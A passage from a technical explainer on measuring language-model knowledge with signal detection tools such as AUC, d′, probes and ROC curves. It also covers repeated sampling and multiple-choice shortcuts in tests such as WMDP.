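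Here Q₁ is the chance that two random correct answers both outscore one random wrong answer, and Q₂ is the chance that one random correct answer outscores two random wrong ones. A tester can calculate both from the data or use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Hanley and McNeil found that the shape of the score distributions made little difference to the result.

For a true AUC of 0.75, the approximations give:

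| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0.069 | 0.61 to 0.89 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.096 | 0.56 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.034 | 0.68 to 0.82 |

With 50 answers, a test can barely distinguish a mediocre scoring function from a very good one. An uneven split between right and wrong answers increases the standard error, which is a problem for hard tests on which a model gets few answers right. Treating the 625 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.017, about a quarter of the correct value. To halve the standard error, the tester needs four times as many answers.

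Comparing models takes even more data. Suppose two models have true AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90. By Hanley and McNeil's calculation, each model must score 176 correct and 176 wrong answers for a one-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that the models score separate sets of answers. If both score the same set, a paired analysis usually needs fewer answers, because their difficulty affects both models.

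Some research on language models uses tests this small. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three signs of confidence in gpt-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Agreement between repeated answers had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it gave to its answer being true. But stated confidence did best on another measure, which tracks the error rate as the model goes on to answer questions it is less sure about. All the differences were within wide confidence intervals, so 50 questions were too few to show which sign was best.

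### Pooling questions or ranking within them

Most tests have many questions, each with several candidate answers. The tester can pool everything, so that a correct answer to one question also competes with wrong answers to the others, or can compare only answers to the same question. The results may be very different:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7 |
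| Question 2 | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 |

Within each question, the correct answer scores higher than both wrong ones, so the AUC is 1. Pooling the questions gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer to question 2 scores lower than both wrong answers to question 1, so the pooled AUC is 6/8, or 0.75. The model ranks the answers to question 2 correctly but gives them all low scores, which could happen if the question is about a hazardous topic and the model tends to reject any answer to it. Response bias that varies between questions can therefore look like poor discrimination when the tester pools the questions.

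Pooling can also make discrimination look better than it is. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, imagine a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and whose confidence in every answer equals its accuracy on that kind of question. With equal numbers of answers to each kind, the pooled AUC is 0.95, because the scores perfectly separate easy questions from hard ones. Within any one question all the scores tie, so the AUC is 0.5 and the scores don't help in choosing an answer.

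Taubenfeld and colleagues also found this difference. They sampled answers from nine open models on four sets of reasoning questions, obtained the models' confidence in several ways, and used it to weight a vote among the answers. Asking for a verdict of 0 or 1 gave the best-calibrated confidence, the one closest to the actual share of correct answers, but it ranked only 52.2% of pairs of answers to the same question correctly. With ten sampled answers, it reduced by 10% the computation needed to match an ordinary majority vote. Using the probability the model assigned to a verdict of 1 ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly and reduced the computation by 46%.

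Within-question scores can differ in how they weight questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues pool the within-question pairs from all questions. With 30 sampled answers, a question that the model gets right 15 times contributes 225 pairs, while one it gets right once contributes 29, so questions that the model gets right about half the time have the most weight. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a score for each question and averages the scores, which gives every question the same weight. Its measure, K, also differs from AUC in giving no credit for ties. A scoring function that gave every answer the same score would have a K of 0 but an AUC of 0.5.

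If a question's answers are all correct or all wrong, it has no pairs of a correct and a wrong answer to compare. If a tester drops every question that the model always gets wrong, the average will cover only questions it sometimes gets right, and may be too high. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this by adding the reference answer whenever the model hasn't produced it.

For a test of hazardous knowledge, it is better to rank answers within each question and average over the questions, because this measures whether the model can recognise the right answer to a given question. Pooling answers across questions suits a test of whether a user could rely on the model's confidence to decide which of its answers to trust. With either method, the uncertainty depends heavily on the number of questions. A thousand sampled answers to each of 50 questions are still evidence about only 50 questions, so a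 tester who estimates the error by resampling should resample whole questions, not single answers.

### Crossing curves and partial areas

Two models can have the same AUC and still perform very differently at the criterion that matters. The model with unequal spreads in the earlier example has an AUC of 0.81. So does a model with equal spreads and a d′ of 1.26. Their hit rates at three false-alarm rates are:

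| False-alarm rate | Hit rate, equal spreads | Hit rate, unequal spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 0.30. The second model yields many more correct answers at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the first is better at 50%. Hanley and McNeil warn that crossing curves can enclose equal areas and recommend a test that compares the separation and the ratio of the spreads.

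One remedy is to report the hit rate at a chosen false-alarm rate. Another is to report partial AUC, the area under only part of the curve. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), a practical review for radiologists, covers both measures and the full area. Up to a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the partial areas for the two models are 0.033 and 0.055, out of a possible 0.10. Dividing by 0.10 gives average hit rates of 0.33 and 0.55, which clearly shows the second model's advantage.

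A partial area that starts at a false-alarm rate of 0 compares the correct answers with only the highest-scoring wrong answers. In the example with seven answers, the area up to a false-alarm rate of 1/4 involves only the wrong answer at 0.7. One correct answer beats it, so the partial area is 1/12. Partial AUC therefore suits a user who samples many candidates and keeps those with the top scores, since a few convincing wrong answers would do the most damage there. But it uses little data. With 25 wrong answers, a limit of 0.10 leaves only the top two or three. The tester should also choose the limit before seeing the curves, because if they cross, a different limit can change which model scores higher.

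### The choice of wrong answers

An AUC depends on both the scoring function and the particular set of right and wrong answers. In the example, with the correct answers and their scores unchanged, leaving out the two lowest-scoring wrong answers, at 0.3 and 0.2, reduces the AUC from 0.75 to 0.50. Adding four absurd answers with scores below 0.1 to the original set raises it to 0.875, because the correct answer scores higher in all 12 new pairs.

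If a share w of the wrong answers are easy and the rest are hard, the pooled AUC is w times the AUC for the easy ones plus 1 − w times the AUC for the hard ones. A model that ranks every correct answer above the easy wrong answers but can only guess between correct answers and hard wrong ones has an AUC of 0.95 if 90% of the wrong answers are easy. Under the normal assumption, Cacioli's results for reference answers convert to AUCs that are mostly close to 0.50 against the models' own mistakes and between 0.89 and 0.99 against randomly chosen wrong answers.

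Gekhman and colleagues use the example question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. They scored two correct answers and four wrong ones in four ways: by the probability of the answer, by that probability adjusted for length, by the probability the model gave to the answer being correct, and by a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states. All four methods rank the correct answer "Volvo" above "BMW engines". Across all eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the shares ranked correctly are 0.375, 0.25, 0.625 and 1, respectively. The third method's share would be 0.69 with half credit for its one tie.

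Gekhman and colleagues sample wrong answers from the model itself because this is a good way to find difficult ones. But each model then has its own set of wrong answers. A more knowledgeable model may make subtler mistakes, which are harder to tell from correct answers, so it could get a lower AUC than a weaker model whose mistakes are obvious. When two models score a shared set of answers, the set should therefore include plausible mistakes from each.

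## What a model can recognise but not produce, and the reverse

An AUC also depends on how the tester gets a score for each answer from the model. Signal detection theory assumes that an observer has one amount of evidence per case, but a language model has no single evidence scale. A tester can base the score on the probability that the model writes the answer, its verdict when asked whether the answer is correct, or its internal states. These scores often rank the same answers differently, so one model can have several AUCs on one set of answers.

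### Three kinds of scoring function

The production probability, P(a | q), is the chance that the model writes answer a in reply to question q. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so some testers correct for length by taking the nth root of P(a | q), where n is the number of tokens in the answer.

For a truth judgement, P(True), the tester shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and records the probability of the reply "correct". Gekhman and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the two permitted replies, so a tendency to refuse does not directly affect the score.

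A probe bypasses the model's output. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, h, for every token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by a list of weights, w, adds a constant, b, and converts the result into a probability that the answer is correct:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The tester chooses w and b to fit answers already labelled right or wrong, then applies the probe to new questions.

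These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B behind the earlier example of the Volvo B58, the bus that shares its name with a BMW engine:

| Answer | Correct? | Production probability | Adjusted for length | Truth judgement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
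| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly (K) | | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

Production probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" above none of them. The truth judgement ranks "Volvo Buses" joint first, but the model is nearly as likely to accept "BMW". Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, but its highest score is 0.465, so a tester who accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would reject all six.

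### Hidden knowledge in three open models

Gekhman and colleagues call the probe internal and the first three methods external, because those three use only the model's output probabilities. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal scoring function gives a significantly higher average K than the best external one.

Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each answered about 1,700 questions on whom a person married, which company made a product, who wrote a book or which label represented a musician. These questions usually have a single answer that is hard to guess. For each question, the model gave its most probable answer and then 1,000 more at a temperature of 1. Another model graded the answers against the reference, and a human check found its grades more than 99% accurate.

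The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external function (0.70 compared with 0.50, for example). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The best external function was always the truth judgement, so even without a probe, the models recognised more than could be seen from their production probabilities.

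On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right, so the only right candidate was the reference answer the researchers had added. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. The figure falls to 7.2% when the model must also give the right answer a probability below 0.01. An answer with a probability of 0.01 would be missing from 1,000 samples only about four times in 100,000, so bad luck can't explain these cases.

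### Whether the probe adds knowledge of its own

The labels that a tester uses to fit a probe contain information that the model may lack. The probe could therefore succeed because it learned the task from them, rather than because the model already encoded the answers.

Gekhman and colleagues took precautions against this. They fitted each probe on 2,000 questions that don't appear in the test, and knowing who wrote one book is little help in identifying who wrote another. Halving the number of training questions barely changed performance, which also suggests that the probe was not storing facts. But it could have picked up a cue from the wording, because its correct training examples matched the dataset's reference answers exactly, while its wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature. The correct answers the researchers later added to the test were also reference answers. Adding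 wrong answers in the same standard wording would show whether the wording affected the results.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested a related objection, that a probe on one model's states may find only information that another model's states also contain. Their probes predicted, from the question alone, whether a given model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model of similar size usually did about as well as probes on the model itself, partly because the models tended to get the same questions right and wrong. They agreed in this way on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On questions where two models differed, probes on a model's own states did about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics.

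This weakens the case for private self-knowledge, but it doesn't refute Gekhman and colleagues' result. Their probe ranks answers to the same question, so it can't succeed by recognising which questions are easy. A developer who wants to know what a model could reveal also doesn't need the knowledge to be unique to that model, but does need to know that it comes from the model rather than from the labels used to train the probe.

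The size of the gap also depends on the task. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares probes with models' own choices and finds a small gap on knowledge tests but larger gaps on tests of reasoning, truthfulness and bias. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the right choice is "undetermined" for about half the questions. Llama 3.1 8B chose it 13–27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38–51% of the time and were more accurate overall. Some of the gap in accuracy may come from a response bias against "undetermined" rather than from knowledge that the model failed to use.

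### How post-training changes the readout

Post-training, which includes instruction tuning, can change what a model represents or how it turns that into an answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) separated these two effects by comparing six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters before and after post-training. Laubrock used both probes and the models' answers to classify German texts as written by a person or an AI, scored the answers by the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human", and converted the AUC into d′.

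The probes did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper segments and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' answers were often near chance or below it. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.24. The model was treating features of human writing as signs of AI. A bias towards answering "human" can't produce a negative d′, because it lowers every text's score equally.

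Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average, and d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons that used identical prompts. The effect varied with the wording of the prompt, and only eight of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease under all three prompts that Laubrock tried.

On a different task, post-training helped. The models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The table gives d′, which could not exceed 4.54 with this number of statements:

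| Model | Probe before | Probe after | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Before post-training, Apertus ranked the statements in roughly the wrong order, even though a probe could separate them perfectly. Post-training corrected the answers. The probe's score did not visibly change, but a change near the maximum would be hard to see.

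To find where the change took place, Laubrock copied internal states from one version of a model into the other. For authorship, copying the states at the words of the text had almost no effect from about the middle of the network upwards. Copying the states at the question and the answer cue that followed it transferred most or all of the difference. In the lower layers, the text states mattered in one of the two models Laubrock traced. For negated statements, the text states mattered to some extent in all four models. Post-training had therefore mainly, but not only, changed how the models read out what they represented.

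Laubrock then fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgements of news texts. The judgements had correct labels in one condition and random labels in another. The d′ of the answers was:

| Test texts | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| News articles like those in training | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Local newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.03 | 1.39 |
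| Short chat messages | −0.21 | −0.58 |

A small amount of training improved the answers from chance to almost perfect on one kind of text and made them worse on another. A poor AUC from a model's answers is therefore weak evidence about what that model could do after a little fine-tuning.

The results also support the objection to probes. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, without a language model, separated the texts as well as the probes or better. A probe fitted to newspaper segments often ranked the chat messages in the wrong order. The texts differed, but labels were needed to establish which differences pointed to an AI. Even for truth, a probe fitted to simple statements ranked negated ones in the wrong order in the untrained versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. Laubrock's probes measure whether someone with labelled examples can extract the information, which is weaker evidence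 than showing that the model itself can identify the answer.

### Larger models, tested without probes

Outsiders can't fit probes to closed models such as GPT-5 because they can't access the internal states. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) instead compares 13 models' answers to different questions about the same 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it. It counts a fact as known if the model could answer four questions about it without the passage, two in the fact's original direction and two in reverse. For example, a model might have to name the club where Oasis played their first gig, and also the band that played its first gig at that club.

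The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. When they reasoned before answering, the share they encoded but could not recall fell to 11–12%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not directly recall, compared with 5–20% of those they had not encoded.

The definitions make this gap look larger, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests for a fact to count as encoded, but all four for it to count as known. The leading passage, about 100 words long, may also help the model guess. The difference between question formats is harder to explain in these ways. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, but on multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. The models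 could recognise the answer in both directions but were worse at producing it in reverse.

Calderon and colleagues, who include Gekhman, suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that appears hidden. If so, a model that never produces an answer in response to one prompt may produce it readily after a different prompt or some reasoning. A low rate of production would then reflect the elicitation method as much as the model.

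### Why recognition often comes first

A model can check an answer by choosing between yes and no, but to produce one it has to choose correctly from a whole vocabulary, often many times in a row. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) traced how the two abilities develop as eight open models learned invented facts. The training sentences stated each fact in several ways, but never as a question. The models learned to verify a fact before they could generate it, and the training loss did not show when this gap opened or closed. When training moved on to unrelated facts, generation collapsed while verification declined more slowly, so a model that has stopped producing a fact may still recognise it.

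Davidson and colleagues found similar gaps in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When given scores to judge, it accepted 80% of correct ones and 12% of incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of 0.17, a slight bias towards rejecting. The raw percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing yields 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test and almost nothing on an open question about a score. But a d′ of 2.0 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92, so the model was good at distinguishing correct scores from incorrect ones, even though it gave the wrong score half the time when asked to produce one.

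More reasoning effort did not close the gap. It made GPT 5.4 more willing to accept both correct and incorrect statements, which is a change of criterion. This seems to conflict with Calderon and colleagues' results, but they compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Davidson and colleagues compared levels of effort. The two studies also tested different facts, and scores and stock prices may be harder to recall by thinking about related information.

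Response bias can also differ between open questions and verification questions. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, refused most open questions on the less familiar topics but was less cautious when asked to verify an answer.

Training can even produce a model that recognises correct answers but cannot generate them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The model accurately distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones but never generated a correct one. Its score for a route was based on how much training had raised that route's probability. If training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion and leaves the probabilities of incorrect routes unchanged, this score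 separates the two perfectly, but the model will still almost never write the correct route.

### Correct output without reliable judgement

The opposite pattern, in which a model can produce a good answer but not recognise one, is less intuitive because people who can write a good answer can usually tell that it is good. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's ability to generate may not depend on a matching ability to understand. Their experiments with text and images supported this, though the results varied by task. The models they tested are now several generations old.

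More recent evidence from mathematics mostly points the other way. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to open-ended, frontier-level problems and then checked their own steps. On all but a few problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had got right. This result is weaker than it looks, because the two shares would be equal for a model that accepted every step. To judge more steps correctly than it got right, a model only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

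The reverse is clearer when facts change. Davidson and colleagues taught their models a fact and then trained them on a new answer to the same question. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A tester who used only random songs as wrong answers would have missed the problem.

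Some apparent failures of judgement are largely response bias. In a pilot study, Laubrock had four commercial models classify chat messages as written by a person or an AI. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages, but GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Opus at most 14%. The AUC based on their confidence ratings ranged across five prompts from 0.53 to 0.73 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.69 to 0.90 for Opus. With some prompts, Opus's ratings separated the two kinds of message well, but it labelled almost all of them "human".

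A low AUC from truth judgements therefore doesn't show that a model can't produce right answers.

### What repeated sampling can recover

A model that recognises right answers might be able to produce them by sampling many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. This works only if the model writes the right answer at least once and the scoring function ranks it first. If good discrimination and enough samples always met these conditions, a high AUC would be as worrying as a high generation score.

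Suppose each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. All n samples fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one right answer, known as coverage, is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, coverage is 63% after 1,000 samples. If p is one in a million, the same number of samples gives only 0.1%, and reaching 95% takes about three million.

Suppose that exactly one of the 1,000 answers is right and that the scoring function has an AUC of 0.99. Each wrong answer outranks the right one with probability 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so on average about 10 of the 999 wrong answers rank above it. More samples raise coverage but also add more wrong answers.

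That average doesn't tell the tester how often the right answer comes first, which depends on how the scores overlap. Here are three ways to get an AUC of 0.99, with p = 0.001 and 1,000 samples:

| How the scores overlap | Chance that the top-scoring answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1% of right answers score below every wrong one, and the rest above every wrong one | 63% |
| Both sets of scores are normal, with equal spreads | 40% |
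| 1% of wrong answers score above every right one | Almost 0 |

In the last case, about ten of the 1,000 candidates are wrong answers that always outscore the correct ones, perhaps because they express a common misconception, so further sampling won't help. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that the success of this kind of search on a given problem depends on the shape of the scoring function's whole ROC curve. They also showed that results with few samples generally can't predict results with many, because the far left of the curve becomes decisive only when there are many wrong answers to reject.

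Accepting any answer above a fixed criterion has a similar limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the chance of success when a program picks at random among the accepted answers. With hit rate H and false-alarm rate FA, let s = pH + (1 − p)FA be the chance that a sample passes. Then

success = (pH / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ]

As n grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success levels off at pH/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. With p = 0.001, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, this limit is 1.8%, because accepted wrong answers outnumber accepted right ones by about 55 to 1. A stricter criterion raises the limit if it cuts false alarms by a larger factor than hits.

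Real scoring functions usually have an AUC well below 0.99. On a set of software-repair tasks, Iyengar measured an AUC of 0.75 within tasks. At that level, about 250 of 999 wrong answers would score higher than a single right one. Combining several judges may not help much, because they often make the same mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

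The coverage formula can also be too optimistic when p varies between problems. Averaged across mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B succeeded in 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but the measured success rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With many more samples, coverage reached 98%, while the accuracy of a majority vote stayed near 43%.

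Gekhman and colleagues' experiment is a direct test of brute force on factual questions. The figures are averages over their three models:

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The model's single most probable answer | 21.2% |
| Majority vote among 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Highest production probability among 1,000 samples | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score among 1,000 samples | 23.7% |
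| Highest probe score, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among 1,000 samples | 44.3% |

Sampling a thousand answers and using a probe to choose among them raised the models' accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. The probe failed to pick out a right answer on almost half the questions where the model had produced one. On other questions, the probe would have picked the right answer, but the model never produced it.

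When success is easy to check, coverage is close to the success rate a user could achieve. In a capture-the-flag task, a program can recognise the hidden text with almost no errors, so a tester who allows one attempt may greatly understate what a user with a large budget could achieve. In laboratory biology, checking a candidate may take an experiment, and a user can't run thousands of them. Better elicitation helps in both settings because it raises p, the chance that a single sample succeeds. If a better prompt raised p from one in a million to one in a hundred, 300 samples would give a coverage of 95%.

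## What multiple-choice scores show

In a multiple-choice test, the tester supplies the right answer and the model only has to pick it out. This makes it a discrimination task, like a two-option forced choice but with more options, so a general reluctance to answer should have little effect on the score. The score can still mislead if the model prefers certain letters, if the options contain clues to the answer, or if the marking rule makes the score depend on response bias.

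### Forced choice with more than two options

Under the equal-spread normal assumptions, the chance of a correct choice follows from d′. Suppose the right option has evidence x. Each wrong option has weaker evidence with probability Φ(x), and the model is correct if all the wrong ones do. With m options, the share of correct choices is

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)ᵐ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Observers A and B, who both have a d′ of 1.68, would score 88% with two options, 75% with four and 57% with ten. Raw scores from tests with different numbers of options are therefore not comparable.

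The score also depends only on the model's top choice. If Model A in the opening example ranked the right option second on all 65 questions it missed, its average within-question AUC would be 0.78. If the right option were equally likely to come second, third or last on those questions, the AUC would be 0.57. A tester who records the probability of every option can tell these cases apart.

Testers often correct scores for guessing. If a model can identify the right answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among m options on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/m, so Model A's 35% would mean that k is about 13%. This correction assumes that the model either can identify the right answer or cannot rule out any option. A model that could rule out two of four options on every question, and guessed between the other two, would score 50%. The correction would put k at one third, although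 the model could not identify the right answer to any question.

*LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024), which introduces a set of 2,457 questions on biology research, acknowledges that models can beat chance by eliminating unlikely wrong options and guessing among the rest. Elimination is a kind of discrimination, but how much it reveals about a model's knowledge depends on how plausible the wrong options are.

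### Preference for certain letters

Some models favour an option because of its letter or position. Suppose a model can work out the answer to 40% of the questions and chooses A on the rest. If the right answers are spread evenly over four letters, it scores 55%, the same as if it guessed the rest at random. It scores 64% if A is right on 40% of the questions, and 46% if A is right on only 10%.

Letter preference is weaker when models reason before answering. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly reduced it in almost all the models tested. Example questions in the prompt can also affect letter preference, since their right answers may be unevenly spread across the letters. One widely used set of examples made the preference stronger in DeepSeek-V3.2 and two smaller models, but had little effect on DeepSeek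 V4 and GPT-5.2. Letter preference is therefore a bigger concern for small models and for tests that don't let a model reason.

Some tests of hazardous knowledge don't let the model reason in writing before it answers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) takes whichever of the four answer letters is most probable as the first token of the reply. This gives a valid answer even if the model would have refused, so refusals don't bias the score, but it may increase the model's preference for particular letters.

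Models that write test questions can also favor certain positions for the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that most of the models studied tended to put the right answer at A when writing mathematics questions. A model that tends to choose A would then score higher than its ability warrants.

Shuffling the answer options is a simple check for response bias. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tests models on the American law school entrance exam, compares accuracy on the same questions before and after shuffling. It also checks whether a model chooses some letters more than others.

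### Answering without the question

Shuffling doesn't remove clues in the options themselves. The right option may be longer or more precise than the others, or the wrong ones may resemble each other. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much these clues reveal. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on options it hadn't seen in training.

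The table includes MMLU, which is a broad set of exam questions, and MMLU-Pro, which is a harder version with more answer options. The last column gives the published figures corrected for guessing.

| Test | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | After correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
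| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |

Adding options made the right answer harder to guess by chance but also added clues to it. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and model-written options seem easier to tell from right answers. The classifier scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a model wrote both the questions and the options.

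These accuracies include lucky guesses, so Chandak and colleagues go too far in treating them as a lower limit on the share of questions that can be solved without reading them. The results show that the clues exist, but not that an ordinary model uses them when it can read the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B still scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, more than twice the chance rate.

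In signal detection terms, clues to the right answer give the model extra evidence unrelated to the question. The test still measures how well the model separates these particular right and wrong options, but a high score is weaker evidence that the model knows the subject.

### Removing the shortcuts from WMDP

Clues are a particular problem for WMDP because developers use it to judge whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of whether removing texts on dual-use biology from a model's training data would keep the model ignorant of the subject. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three open models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%.

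The researchers made two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. The second is a cloze test, which never shows the model the list of options. A program puts each candidate answer after the question and picks the one with the highest length-adjusted probability. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that make no sense without the list, such as questions with the option "all of the above".

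The researchers trained the last two models in the table themselves, one on the full data and the other on data with the biology texts removed.

| Model | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | Remaining 868 | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Full training data | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
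| Biology texts removed | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |

The model trained without the biology texts seems to have some hazardous knowledge when given the full test, but it does no better than chance on the cloze version. The choice of version also affects comparisons between models. Gemma-3 4B scores eight points higher than the researchers' full-data model on the full test but is level with it on the cloze version.

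The stricter versions may remove too much, because the shortcut questions they drop also provide some evidence of knowledge. Removing the biology texts from training lowered the score by 24 points on the shortcut questions but by only about nine on the remaining 868. A model that knows some biology may find the right option without seeing the question, either because that option is the only true statement on the list or because the model can work out what the question must have been.

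The cloze version also scores answers differently, by the probability that the model produces them. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, this ranked answers less accurately than truth judgements did. It also gives the model no chance to reason. Part of Llama 3.1's drop from 65% to 46% may therefore reflect the weaker scoring method rather than the loss of shortcuts, so a low cloze score alone is not good evidence that a model would fail to recognise the right answer.

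O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the model trained on filtered data scored lower just because it was less familiar with multiple choice. They gave nearly 99,000 practice documents in that format to two of their models, one trained on the full data and one on filtered data. Each gained only about two points on the 868 questions, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the gap between them.

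### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options and marking the answers the model writes. In their method, answer matching, a second model checks whether each answer means the same as a reference answer, so it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

To test the method, they used hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, because a program can check the answers. They compared several ways of marking Qwen2.5-7B with the program's verdicts on its free answers. Their measure of agreement, Scott's π, allows for agreement by chance:

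π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

| Method | Agreement with ground truth (π) |
|---|---|
| Cloze | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Options judged one at a time | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching answers to a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 matching answers to a reference | 0.98 |

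Judging the options one at a time gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But at these accuracies, a π of 0.43 means this one-at-a-time judging agreed with the ground truth on only about 72% of the questions. Two methods can therefore give nearly the same average score while marking different answers correct.

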